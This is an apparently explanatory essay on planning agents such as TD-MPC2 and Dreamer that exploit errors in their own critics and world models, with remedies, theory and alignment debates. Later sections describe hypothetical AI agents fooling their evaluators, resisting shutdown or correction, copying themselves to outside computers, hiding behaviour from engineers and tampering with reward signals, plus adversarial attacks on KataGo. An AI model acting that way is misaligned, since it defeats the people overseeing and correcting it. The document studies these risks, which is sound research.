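Two features of the measurement make the largest figures look worse. Errors build up towards the start of an episode, and Lin and colleagues measured there because the effect is easier to see. The percentages are also relative to the policy prior's return, which can be so low that a modest error becomes a huge percentage. On the humanoid running task, *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports a score of 8 for TD-MPC2's policy prior alone and 136 with the planner.

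The problem is still real. In the high-dimensional tasks, the value estimates did not get closer to the true values during training, and TD-MPC2 had already done poorly on many humanoid tasks in earlier benchmarks.

Lin and colleagues attribute the error to a mismatch between the part of the agent that acts and the part that the critic evaluates. An agent that follows its own actor will try an action it overrates, receive less than predicted, and correct its estimate. In TD-MPC2, the planner chooses the actions that go into the replay buffer, but the critic's training targets depend on the action that the policy prior would choose next. The policy prior learns to pick actions that the critic rates highly, including overrated ones, while the planner often picks others. The agent therefore rarely tries the overrated actions, and their inflated values keep entering the targets.

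Planning can leave a critic's errors uncorrected. In one example, an agent moves through a graph of six states, two of them end states. The rewards are known, the critic is wrong about the end states, and the planner looks one step ahead. When the agent starts on the left, the planner always takes the best route and collects a reward of 10. The agent never visits the other end state, which the critic overrates, so that error remains. When the agent later starts on the right, the error leads it to the worse end state. An agent that followed the critic without planning would have gone to the overrated state first and corrected the error.

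Here the correction comes later because the planner performs well. Lin and colleagues also derive a bound, which they call loose, under which the gap between the planner and the policy prior can grow from one round of training to the next. On the humanoid running task, the critic's error grew almost linearly over two million steps when the planner looked one step ahead. When it looked three steps ahead, the error grew faster at first and then more slowly.

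### How much does looking ahead help?

A planner adds up predicted rewards for a few steps before it relies on the critic, which should make it less sensitive to the critic's errors. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) bounds the loss in return for an agent with a perfect world model. If the critic's error is at most ε in every state, an agent that looks one step ahead can lose up to 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and a planner that looks H steps ahead can lose up to 2γᴴε/(1 − γᴴ). At γ = 0.99 and H = 3, these limits are about 198ε and 65ε.

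Lin and colleagues describe the improvement as a factor of at least γᴴ⁻¹, which is only 0.98 at these settings. Their fuller expression is γᴴ⁻¹(1 − γ)/(1 − γᴴ), or about 0.33, which is the ratio of 65 to 198. The critic's estimate still has a weight of 0.97 in the score of each plan. The bound falls because it counts the critic's error once every three steps instead of at every step.

Even 65ε is a weak guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 100 at this discount factor, so a critic error of about 1.5 in a single state makes the bound almost meaningless.

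In practice, planning helps more than such a bound would suggest. Spieler and Behnke compared TD-MPC2 with its own policy prior on eight simulated control tasks, and the average score was 657 with the planner and 367 without it. The planner corrects many of the policy prior's bad choices even though it uses a flawed critic. Far more capable planners might not do the same, because a stronger search also finds more of the critic's errors.

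### Keeping the actor close to the planner

The fix in *TD-M(PC)²* adds one term to the policy prior's training. TD-MPC2 already trains the policy prior to choose actions that the critic rates highly, with a small bonus for randomness. The added term rewards the policy prior for choosing actions that the planner was likely to choose in the same situation, according to distributions stored in the replay buffer. The policy prior then proposes fewer actions that the agent has never tried, and the critic's targets depend on fewer untested estimates. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and no extra computation.

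The critic's estimates moved much closer to the true returns on all four measured tasks. Across 14 humanoid tasks, the final average score more than doubled. On seven other difficult tasks, the average improved only slightly, and most of that improvement came from three tasks with the simulated dog.

Lin and colleagues also tried a policy prior that only imitated the planner and ignored the critic. It did almost as well on the two tasks where they tested it. So the benefit seems to come from avoiding untested actions, and the exact strength of the constraint mattered little.

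The constraint keeps the policy prior near actions in the replay buffer that the planner chose earlier in training, when it was worse. Another agent, BMPC, avoids this by rerunning the planner on stored situations and training the policy prior to imitate the new plans. But the agent never carries out those plans in the environment. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient TDMPC* that the planner may exploit errors when it makes these plans, and that no new experience would then correct the errors.

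### When the critic is too low

Spieler and Behnke repeated the measurement on another hard task, in which the simulated dog has to run. Early in training, TD-MPC2's critic overestimated the return, though by less than Lin and colleagues had found on their tasks. By the end, it underestimated the return. They conclude that the mechanism may be more complicated than systematic overestimation.

The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks, and the largest errors in *TD-M(PC)²* came from humanoids with many more action dimensions than the dog. The stage of training also matters, since the sign of the error changed within a single task. TD-MPC2 trains on the lower of two estimates, which may also have pulled the values down, although Spieler and Behnke did not test this.

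They also tested how TD-MPC2's critic rates behaviour better than TD-MPC2's own, by running BMPC's stronger policy on the same task and comparing its returns with the critic's estimates. The critic underestimated the returns of these episodes, except those with low returns, where it was fairly accurate. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained without a planner, the critic gave nearly the same low value to every episode, apparently because its training data contained no actions that led to high returns.

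A critic can therefore overrate actions that its own actor proposes and underrate better ones that the agent has not discovered. Both errors come from a lack of experience, but an optimiser exploits only overrating. The planner favours overrated plans, and if it carries them out, it gets evidence against them. It passes over underrated plans and gets no evidence about them, so underrating can last longer.

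Exploitation isn't always severe. Spieler and Behnke also added their planner to a Dreamer agent and tested it on Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-jointed pendulum. The difference between predicted and actual returns was small. They suggest that the prediction horizon was short enough to limit errors and that replanning at every step corrected some of the remaining errors.

### Averaging several models

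Averaging several estimates of each plan's value reduces how much the chosen plan is overestimated, provided the estimates have independent errors. In the example with 100 worthless plans, averaging four estimates would halve the noise, so the chosen plan would have an estimated value of about 1.25 instead of 2.5. Averaging would not help if the estimates all had the same errors.

Evers and colleagues applied this to BMPC. Their agent, EfficientTDMPC, has four networks that each predict the next latent state, and it averages a plan's score over all of them. The networks start with different random weights but train on the same recorded sequences, so they probably share some mistakes. In a test on five tasks, adding an ensemble of two, four or eight networks to BMPC raised the area under the learning curve by 10, 22 and 33 per cent respectively. This area is larger when an agent learns faster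 or scores higher. Evers and colleagues chose four networks to limit training time.

EfficientTDMPC also averages scores that use the critic's estimates at several points along a plan. The usual score uses the critic's estimate only at the final state, so one inflated estimate there can determine which plan is chosen. Suppose that two plans have no predicted rewards and there is no discounting. The critic's estimates are 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12 along plan A, and 4 at every step along plan B. The usual score is 12 for A and 4 for B, so the planner would choose A. The average over all six depths is 3.7 for A and 4 for B, so the planner chooses B. This avoids the error if the 12 was inflated, but misses a real reward at the end of a long approach if the 12 was correct.

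With all its changes, EfficientTDMPC reached BMPC's final average performance in 57 per cent fewer environment steps. Training took about as long, 47 minutes per 100,000 steps compared with 45, because Evers and colleagues had the agent compare one-eighth as many plans when refreshing old training targets. The faster learning is only indirect evidence of less exploitation of errors.

### Penalising uncertain plans

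Pessimistic methods go further than averaging by lowering a plan's score when the estimates behind it are uncertain. They usually measure this uncertainty by how much several critics or models disagree.

Spieler and Behnke tested how well disagreement between critics predicts low returns and critic error, using a version of BMPC with five critics on the dog running task. With the standard sampling planner, the rank correlation (which runs from −1 to 1) between disagreement and return was −0.88, so episodes with more disagreement tended to have lower returns. The correlation between disagreement and the size of the critic's error was 0.68. With their own planner, the correlations were −0.80 and 0.46. Disagreement is useful evidence of error, but five critics can also agree on a wrong value.

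In the same study, Spieler and Behnke added a penalty to an already trained TD-MPC2, and its mean score on eight humanoid tasks fell from 761 to 166. The penalty, which they subtracted from a plan's score, was 1 per cent of the product of the mean and standard deviation of the critics' estimates.

Nearly all of that drop came from one task, reaching for a point in space, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399. The formula may be partly responsible. Returns are far larger in this task than in the others, and if all the rewards in a task doubled, a plan's score would double but the penalty would quadruple. Adding the same penalty to BMPC improved the score on five of the eight tasks but still lowered it on the reaching task, from 4,125 to 2,279.

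Evers and colleagues used pessimism only when creating training targets for the policy prior. It helped on tasks that can end early, such as humanoid walking, but not on others, so they turned it on only for tasks that can end early. They have not shown that this rule works on other benchmarks. On the walking task, a penalty weight of 10 worked best, and a weight of 30 was worse but still better than no penalty.

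*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) uses a more adaptive penalty. Its agent, PL-MPC, builds on TD-M(PC)² and lowers the critic's estimate at the end of a plan when the critics disagree, with a stronger penalty when the disagreement is high relative to recent levels. PL-MPC also uses more real rewards in the critic's targets and makes the policy prior imitate actions from successful episodes more closely.

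The largest gains came on two difficult humanoid tasks. The average score rose from 98 to 387 on a task that involves balancing on an unstable board, and from 199 to 466 on a hurdles task. Removing only the disagreement penalty lowered these scores to 206 and 296, so the penalty seems to have contributed to both gains. But the results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 255 and 200 for the full method. PL-MPC also scored lower than TD-M(PC)² on five of the thirteen humanoid tasks, including running, where it scored 658 compared with 852.

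Boyalakuntla and colleagues treat disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty, not as a calibrated measure of the critic's error. Their diagnostics track how training proceeds, not whether the critic became more accurate. The gains are therefore weaker evidence about overestimation than the direct comparison with true returns in *TD-M(PC)²*.

Too much pessimism is also a problem. Lin and colleagues warn that lowering the values of all untested actions can make a planner too cautious to try anything new. An agent that sticks to familiar actions avoids exploiting its critic's errors, but it also stops improving.

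### Why an imperfect model can almost always mislead

These remedies reduce exploitation but do not remove it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a world model could differ from reality and still never mislead an agent about which behaviour is better.

Suppose a robot reaches its goal 80 per cent of the time by the left route and 78 per cent by the right, while its world model predicts 79 and 81 per cent. Each prediction is off by no more than three points, but a robot that relies on the model will take the worse route. Its choice depends on how the model ranks the routes, and a small error can reverse that ranking.

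The paper makes this the definition of exploitation. Let T be the real rules by which states change and T′ the model's version, and let J be the expected return of a policy. The two are exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In other words, reality favours one policy and the model favours the other.

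The main theorem shows that an imperfect model ranks at least one pair of policies the wrong way round in any set that contains a policy and every slight variation of its action probabilities. The model's errors therefore can't be limited to rating two policies as equal when one is really better. The theorem assumes that at least two policies have different values in the model, that at least two have different values in reality, and that the two rankings are not identical.

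The proof uses small changes to a policy. For any policy, one direction of change raises the real return fastest, and one raises the model's return fastest. If these directions differ, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, and the policies before and after that change form an exploiting pair. If the directions agree everywhere, the model and reality must rank all policies identically. This last step is difficult and depends on return being a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities.

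Restricting the agent to policies within any fixed distance of the best achievable return, or to nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help, because the theorem covers those sets too. It is less clear whether restricting the agent to a small finite set of policies helps. For reward functions, an earlier result by Skalse and colleagues guarantees that a harmless imperfect substitute exists for almost any finite set of policies, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the equivalent guarantee for world models.

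### How far ahead can an agent safely plan?

Since some reversal is nearly unavoidable, the paper then asks when all reversals are small. It allows a tolerance ε, and counts a pair only if reality prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. The model's error δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to what happens next. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such pair exists as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

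H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For a tolerance of 1 and an error of 0.01, this gives (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps, or a discount factor of about 0.91. The agents in this field use much longer horizons. The next table solves the formula for the error, to show how small it would have to be for the guarantee to hold.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Largest error, tolerance of 1 | Largest error, tolerance of a tenth of the maximum return |
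|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (TD-MPC2, short episodes) | 20 steps | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 (TD-MPC2, longer episodes) | 100 steps | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.997 (DreamerV3) | 333 steps | 0.000009 | 0.0003 |

A tolerance of 1 is very strict for DreamerV3, because the maximum return at its discount factor is 333. But even with a tolerance of 33, the model's probabilities could be off by no more than 0.0003 for any action in any state. No learned model of a complex game is likely to be that accurate everywhere. Lowering γ would make the accuracy requirement easier to meet, but it would also change the goal so that the agent gives less weight to distant rewards.

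The formula is a worst-case result, so an agent that doesn't meet it won't necessarily go wrong. The error δ comes from the worst state and action, which the agent may never encounter. If the model is completely wrong about one action missing from its training data, δ is close to 1, and the guaranteed horizon shrinks to about 2 steps at a tolerance of 1, however accurate the model is elsewhere. The theorem also shows only that some pair of policies is misranked, and the optimiser may never have to choose between them.

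The results apply to problems with finite numbers of states and actions, in which the agent sees the full state. Robots have continuous actions, and an agent that plays a game from images usually can't see the game's full state. The theory also compares two versions of how the world changes while holding the reward function fixed, so it doesn't cover errors in the reward predictor or the critic. This matters for DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which rely on the critic for most of the return.

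### Attacks by an outside opponent

Ha and Schmidhuber called their controller's fireball trick an "adversarial policy". In an adversarial attack, however, an opponent searches for a system's errors and benefits from them. Here the controller exploited errors in its own world model and performed poorly in the real game as a result.

The best-known case is KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It searches with a learned value function and the exact rules of Go, so its world model has no errors to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. The opponent was weak enough for amateurs to beat, but it won by steering KataGo into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged. In one kind of position, KataGo treated a large ring-shaped group of stones as safe until it was too late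 to save them.

A follow-up study by Tseng and colleagues in 2024 tested three defences: training on hand-built positions of this kind, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some worked against the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

An agent's own optimiser can find only the errors that its search reaches, and the agent has a chance to learn from each one it acts on. An opponent, however, keeps looking for positions that the agent would rarely produce in its own training games. Good scores in ordinary play, or a critic that is accurate on the agent's usual behaviour, therefore provide little protection against an opponent.

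### When experience corrects the error

An agent that can act in its environment corrects overrated plans by trying them. The agent in *Plan Online, Learn Offline* does this deliberately by training several critics and giving extra value to states where their estimates differ, the reverse of a pessimistic penalty. In a simulated maze with no rewards, the agent kept heading for unvisited places because the critics still gave them high values. After a visit, the critics learned the true low value and the agent moved on. With 32-step plans, it explored the maze far more thoroughly than an agent that moved at random.

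Whether the same error helps or harms an agent can therefore depend on whether the agent can test it safely. Optimism works in a simulated maze because a wasted trip does almost no harm. A robot that overrates a plan involving a fall down the stairs would also get accurate feedback, but the fall might damage it too badly to try again.

Correction also requires the agent to try the behaviour it overrates. TD-MPC2 collected new experience throughout training and still failed to correct its critic, because the planner's actions differed from the ones the critic was rating. Ha and Schmidhuber's model learned only from random play, so it could not learn about situations that only a skilled player reaches. Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder tasks to require repeated rounds in which the controller gathers new data and the model trains on it.

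Offline agents such as Dreamer 4 get no such correction, and more imagination training gives the actor more chances to find errors. Offline methods therefore try to keep the policy near the recorded data. Dreamer 4 does this with an imitation penalty, while other methods lower the imagined reward where several models disagree. MOReL ends the episode when the policy enters a highly uncertain situation, so the policy can't collect imagined rewards beyond it.

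## Whether a capable agent should be built around an explicit evaluator

When TD-MPC2's planner exploits an error in its critic, a simulated robot falls over and the score drops. The same kind of error would be more serious in an agent that planned in the real world with more than human ability, and researchers disagree about whether to build such an agent around an explicit evaluator. Yann LeCun favors this design because he thinks it would keep the agent controllable. Steven Byrnes and Alex Turner both work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Byrnes accepts much of LeCun's design but argues that nobody knows what to put in the evaluator. Turner rejects the design because a planner that searches for the highest score is, in effect, also searching for the evaluator's mistakes.

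### LeCun's cost module

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent that chooses its actions by planning. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, an actor proposes actions, and a world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module assigns those states a cost, which works like a negative reward, and the agent searches for the actions with the lowest total cost.

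The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost measures the agent's immediate "discomfort", and engineers write it so that training can't change it. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the agent and breaches of hard-coded behavioural limits as examples of intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper also suggests a high cost for a low battery and low costs for standing up, meeting new situations and receiving praise. Another term would raise the cost when nearby people are in pain, giving the agent a kind of empathy.

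LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent's behaviour can't drift as it learns, although a configurator module may adjust it for different tasks. Unlike DreamerV3, which has only a learned estimate of its reward function, LeCun's agent has the cost function itself and applies it to imagined states. For a simple cost, such as one based on battery charge, this removes a source of error. But the cost function still gets its input from learned perception and a learned world model, and the critic is still an estimate.

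As in TD-MPC2, an error in the critic could determine which plan the agent chooses. An engineer who checked only the intrinsic cost would miss the error.

LeCun expects careful engineering to deal with such problems. He believes that future systems will pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails and so be safe by construction, and he compares this to making aeroplanes safe (Digital Watch, *Steering the future of AI*). On 12 October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that better system architecture and safety engineering could control the risks of AI agents (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制*, 2026). He also argued that day that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so a system able to dominate humanity can't suddenly appear (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026).

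Earlier that month, Forlini (2026) asked Yann LeCun, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, about recent incidents, including OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes and said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." The agents did not use his architecture, so the incidents are not evidence for or against it.

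### Why Byrnes expects the wrong goal

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) objects that LeCun's paper covers the social drives in a few phrases and gives no technical argument that they would make an agent kind or controllable. Some of the other drives would make the agent harder to control. An agent penalized for low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. Byrnes doubts that removing this penalty would help much, because many useful goals, even designing a better solar cell, also give an agent reasons to resist interference.

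The social drives are harder to write, because no simple rule detects joy or pain. Byrnes guesses that LeCun might have people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy or in pain. A network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain counting against the total. The engineers would then freeze this network and install it in the intrinsic cost, so the "hard-wired" part of the agent would contain a learned network with its own errors.

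That network would have to score situations unlike any in the labelled video, and the critic would have to estimate costs for plans unlike any the agent had tried. Planning makes both problems worse. Byrnes imagines an agent that likes films of happy people and starts editing its own. It finds that certain textures greatly raise the network's score, so it makes more of them. Similarly, an agent that can invent new technology will consider very unusual plans, and if the critic wrongly gives one of them a low cost, the planner will prefer it. The programmers would say that the plan exploits an error, but the agent would score it as the best plan available.

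LeCun's rule that the intrinsic cost must never change would block corrections as well as harmful updates. If the frozen cost network overrates certain films, experience won't correct it, and the critic will accurately learn that making them leads to low cost. Engineers would have to replace the network, and the critic would keep its old estimates until it retrained.

In Byrnes's view, the ordinary way for such an agent to fail is that its planner, critic and world model all work as designed and the resulting plan still harms people. He thinks more exotic failures, such as a hidden second planner inside the world model, are unlikely in these agents and easier to prevent.

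### When the reward function can adapt

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose an evaluator that people could correct. Its reward function would be a neural network that selects and combines measurements to suit a user's request, and the user's feedback would adjust the network over time. For a request to improve someone's fitness, it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken.

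Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that correcting the reward function doesn't directly correct the agent's plans. An agent uses its learned value function to judge a complicated new plan, because the reward arrives only after it acts. Training tends to make the two functions agree in familiar situations, but a capable planner will come up with unfamiliar ones, where they may disagree. The reward can correct the value function afterwards, but that is too late if the plan was to copy the agent onto outside computers or to edit the reward function.

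As an example of such a disagreement, Byrnes notes that many people avoid an addictive drug that their brains would find rewarding, because they have learned to expect a bad outcome. That may be good for them, but if an agent's learned evaluation overrides its reward function in the same way, the programmer who wrote that function would have trouble predicting what the agent will pursue.

His account fits TD-MPC2 well, but it fits DreamerV3, which has no planner, less directly.

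In an earlier essay, Byrnes listed reasons why a critic might go wrong even if the reward function is right. Several goals may fit the same rewards, the agent may credit the wrong event for a reward, and its concepts may change as it learns. He described the problem as a difference between the value function and the reward function. A reader pointed out that the two should differ anyway, and that a critic is correct if it satisfies

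V(s) = r + γV(s′)

on average over what happens next, where r is the reward and s′ the next state. Byrnes agreed that he had been mixing up rewards and sums of rewards. The reader also suggested that safety needs a critic whose predictions are almost never catastrophically bad, however good they are on average. The losses that train the critics in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 don't enforce this, because they add up errors across many states, and a huge error on a state that never appears in training costs nothing.

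Byrnes also explains why researchers have been able to build impressive agents despite these problems. If an agent misbehaves, its engineers turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. He expects this to work until an agent can plan well enough to foresee the intervention and prevent it, perhaps by hiding its behavior. LeCun's point about gradual progress only partly answers this. Gradual progress gives engineers more chances to learn from agents that don't anticipate correction, but those lessons may not carry over to an agent that does. Neither LeCun nor Byrnes has shown how much warning engineers would get.

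Even so, Byrnes says the separation matters to his work because the world model and the value function are two data structures with known locations and update rules. This allows more kinds of intervention, even if the numbers in each are unreadable. A commenter replied that the labels can mislead, since the actor may pursue something other than what the critic rates highly. The CoinRun agent did this when it walked through the wall.

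### Turner's case against optimising an evaluator

Turner objects to agents whose main aim is a high score from an evaluator. Suppose engineers want an AI to make diamonds. They train an evaluator to estimate how many diamonds a plan would produce, and an actor to propose plans that the evaluator rates highly. Turner argues that even if both parts work as intended, the actor aims for high estimates, not diamonds. A plan that tricks the evaluator into an absurdly high estimate would serve that aim better than a plan that makes diamonds.

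Turner doesn't think a better evaluator would solve this. If the agent can consider every possible plan, some plan will probably fool almost any judge. Even a panel of people who spent thousands of years assessing each plan could fail, because a plan might contain something that impairs their thinking. He is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident that this holds even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter.

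Turner objects to agents whose aim is to maximise an evaluator's output, not to using rewards in training or comparing options. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator, but his aim in life isn't to maximise its output. The failure doesn't require anyone to tamper with the evaluator, which could be a purely mathematical function. Turner expects the problem to be mild if the agent chooses from only a small set of actions.

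To explain the alternative, he contrasts two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard. One child wants his mother to rate him highly. As he gets cleverer, he finds ways to raise her ratings that have nothing to do with work. The other child wants to work hard. When his friends start talking about a video game before class, he predicts that he will get distracted and starts thinking of ways to leave. His values influence which plans he thinks of, and he has no reason to look for a plan that would fool them.

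Turner's sketch of such an AI starts with an empty plan. The world model generates five changes, and the planner accepts a change if it increases the predicted number of diamonds, then repeats this until it finds no improvement. The agent also predicts the effects of its own thinking, so it would avoid a line of thought that seemed likely to deceive it and lead to fewer diamonds. Turner says the code leaves a lot out. The code still has an evaluator, since it compares predicted numbers of diamonds. The main differences are that a learned generator limits which plans are evaluated, and that the agent can steer away from plans it suspects.

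### Does every strong search have this problem?

One critic replied that the danger comes from strong selection of any kind. A capable agent's plans must be strongly selected for something, and if that something is slightly wrong, the outcome may be bad. An agent aimed at evaluations might fool its evaluator, and an agent of Turner's preferred kind might have learned the wrong value. For example, it could come to value pictures of diamonds if its trainers once mistook them for real diamonds and rewarded the plan that made them. The critic added that an evaluator doesn't need to be perfect, only good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its errors.

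Turner answers that small flaws do far less damage in values than in evaluators. A person who loses a few of the habits that make up their liking for sweets still likes sweets. But a single plan that the evaluator badly overrates can ruin an agent that searches all possible plans.

Byrnes was not convinced that the two designs differ so much. He argued that if the agent's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the programmer will see its plans as exploits in either design. The conflict is less visible in Turner's design because the programmer is outside the agent. Byrnes thought Turner was really objecting to simple evaluators that never update and that face an enormous range of plans. Turner later attributed some of the disagreement to his own unclear writing, and specified that he meant agents that optimise mainly or only the evaluator's output.

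This narrower claim is easier to defend, and it still covers planners that rank every candidate by its score.

In a related forum discussion, one participant doubted that the safety properties of powerful AI need to withstand an adversary, reasoning that if a system is trying to break its own safety properties, its designers have already failed. Another participant answered that the adversary is the agent's own planner. In an agent with a tree search, an action network and a value network, the first two work together to find states that the value network rates highly, including states it overrates.

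Another participant disagreed, and the two argued about an agent trained to value diamonds. Its value function also gives high scores to an imitation that is much easier to mass-produce. The second participant thought the agent would rarely look for the imitation, because its experience had taught it to think about things like mines and jewellers. The first thought a good planner would find it anyway. Similarly, people who value saving lives have considered uploading minds into computers, although nothing like that was involved when they came to value it.

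The two eventually traced their disagreement to whether an agent optimises its value function or only uses it to help pursue other goals. Both were willing to say that an agent optimises its value function if it searches with a world model and picks the action with the highest expected value. MuZero and TD-MPC2 come close to this design, as does LeCun's proposed agent if its costs are treated as negative value. The second participant's optimism therefore doesn't extend to these planners without further argument.

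*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) examines the same weakness in proposals that use one AI system to help align another. It subjectively rates all of the proposals as carrying some risk that the main system will exploit the helper, and many as carrying a high risk. It treats flaws in the main system as less of a concern, since a well-aligned system that outsiders can trick is not necessarily dangerous. A critic resembles the helper because its errors affect what the rest of the agent pursues.

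### How the agent proposes its plans

The most promising reply to the adversarial argument is that a planner could draw its plans from a generator trained on past successes, so the evaluator would mostly judge the kind of plan it judges well. For comparison, a program that freely adjusts pixels to raise an imperfect face classifier's score may produce meaningless patterns that score extremely well. But if a generator trained on photographs of faces produces 10,000 images and the classifier picks the best five, those five will probably still be faces, as one participant in the discussion predicted.

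This protection weakens as the agent samples more plans from the generator. Suppose one plan in 100,000 exploits an error in the evaluator, and such a plan always gets the highest score.

| Plans compared | Chance that the planner picks an exploit |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.003% |
| 512 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

The chance of picking at least one exploit also grows with the number of decisions. If the draws were independent, an agent that compared 512 plans at each of 500 decisions would pick at least one exploit in about 92 per cent of episodes. Whether that matters depends on how much harm a single bad decision can do.

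The critic who defended evaluators accepted that relying on past successes would improve safety for a while, but expected that people would eventually want very novel plans, which would bring back the original problem. Another commenter argued that an agent needs to plan against a learned reward when it has no existing behaviour to copy and can't practise enough by trial and error.

TD-MPC2 meets this condition only in part. Its policy prior proposes few of the sequences, and later rounds of the search can move away from familiar behaviour. The policy prior also isn't a record of past successes, because it is trained on the critic's scores. This fits a warning from the forum discussion that an actor trained on a value function learns the value function's mistakes without having to search for them. When Lin and colleagues kept TD-MPC2's policy prior closer to the planner's earlier choices,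 the critic's overestimates shrank. This change made the agent more like the generator of past successes that Turner's critics describe.

DreamerV3 doesn't search when it acts, but its actor can still learn the evaluator's errors during training. Limiting the number of plans an agent compares when it acts is therefore not enough to avoid those errors if its actor has already trained for millions of steps on the same evaluator.

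### Short horizons and late corrections

The severe version of Turner's argument applies only to an agent that has a wide choice of actions and plans far enough ahead to do something like deceive a person. TD-MPC2 meets neither condition, because it searches over three motor commands at a time. Its critic can still overrate the state that those commands lead to, as the humanoid results showed.

WebDreamer, the web agent that plans with a language model, can act on real websites, so it has a much wider choice of actions than TD-MPC2. But its search is weak, because it compares only three candidate actions, all proposed by a language model. TD-MPC2 has a fairly strong search over a narrow set of actions. An agent with both a strong search and broad actions would be much closer to what Turner and Byrnes have in mind, and experiments on TD-MPC2 can't establish how badly such an agent would behave.

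Byrnes's argument also depends on whether the critic learns in time. Learning in time is easier in a simulator, where failures do no lasting harm. People can also help correct errors. If a language model learns to exploit the reward model that trains it, people will see and label the bad outputs, and the reward model will improve. Repeated often enough, this might produce a sound evaluator, provided the outputs don't fool people too.

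Correcting the critic may not remove the actor's habit of exploiting it. One forum participant imagined an actor that finds a new error every 100 training steps, while the critic takes 50 steps to correct each one. Exploitation then earns reinforcement half the time and, on this account, never earns a penalty. Another participant replied that behaviour that works earns reinforcement all the time, so the habit of exploiting errors would weaken relative to it.

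In DreamerV3, where the actor learns from Rₜ − vₜ, training penalises a particular exploit once the critic has corrected its error. Suppose an action leads to a state that the critic wrongly valued at 10, and the alternative is truly worth 1. After the critic learns that the overrated state is worth 0, its estimate for the preceding state will settle between 0 and 1. Rₜ − vₜ is then negative for the exploit and positive for the alternative. But this teaches the actor about only one action in one kind of situation, and it may not discourage the next exploit.

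Further experience doesn't help if the evaluator is frozen or the damage is permanent. Dreamer 4's reward predictor is already frozen, and LeCun's agent would keep its intrinsic cost fixed by design while its critic continued to learn. LeCun also wants the cost module to be differentiable, so that the agent can calculate how to change its actions to lower the predicted cost. Researchers use the same kind of calculation to find small changes to an image that fool a classifier. If the intrinsic cost contained a learned detector of human happiness, as in Byrnes's guess, LeCun's planner would have an efficient way to find the detector's errors, and experience would not correct them.

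## Wireheading: when the predictor learns to value the reward signal

Experience can correct a critic that overrates a plan, but it reinforces wireheading, because the agent does receive the reward. If an agent tampers with its reward signal even once, its reward predictor gets an example in which tampering was rewarded, and the critic and actor then learn from the new predictions. Whether an agent ever tampers depends partly on what its reward predictor responded to before it had any experience of tampering.

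### Two explanations for the same rewards

A reward predictor is trained to predict the reward the agent received, whatever the designers meant that reward to indicate. Suppose a counter beside a goal area sends a robot a reward of 1 at every step when a diamond lies in the area. "A diamond is in the goal area" and "the counter reads 1" are then true on the same steps, so a predictor that relies on either one fits the data perfectly.

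This resembles the coin and the wall in CoinRun, except that the reward there followed the coin, so levels with the coin elsewhere favoured the goal that the designers intended. Here the reward follows the counter, so if the diamond and the counter ever disagree, the data will train the predictor away from valuing the diamond.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) describe the general problem in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. If people send an agent a large reward to show that something has satisfied them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this conclusion.

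A toy predictor shows how the change happens. It has two weights, one that applies when a diamond is in place and one that applies when the counter reads 1, and its prediction is the sum of the weights that apply. After each step, training moves each of those weights by half of the prediction error. The predictor starts with all its weight on the diamond. It makes no errors in ordinary experience, so its weights don't change until the robot discovers that knocking the counter makes it read 1 with no diamond in place. From then on, tampered and ordinary steps alternate.

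| Experience so far | Weight on the diamond | Weight on the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps only | 1 | 0 |
| One tampered step | 1 | 0.5 |
| One tampered and one ordinary step | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Two of each | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Ten of each | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Each tampered step raises the weight on the counter. The predictor then overestimates the reward on the ordinary step that follows, and training corrects this by lowering both weights. Each pair of steps removes a quarter of the remaining weight on the diamond. By the end, the predictor is more accurate than at the start, but it barely responds to diamonds.

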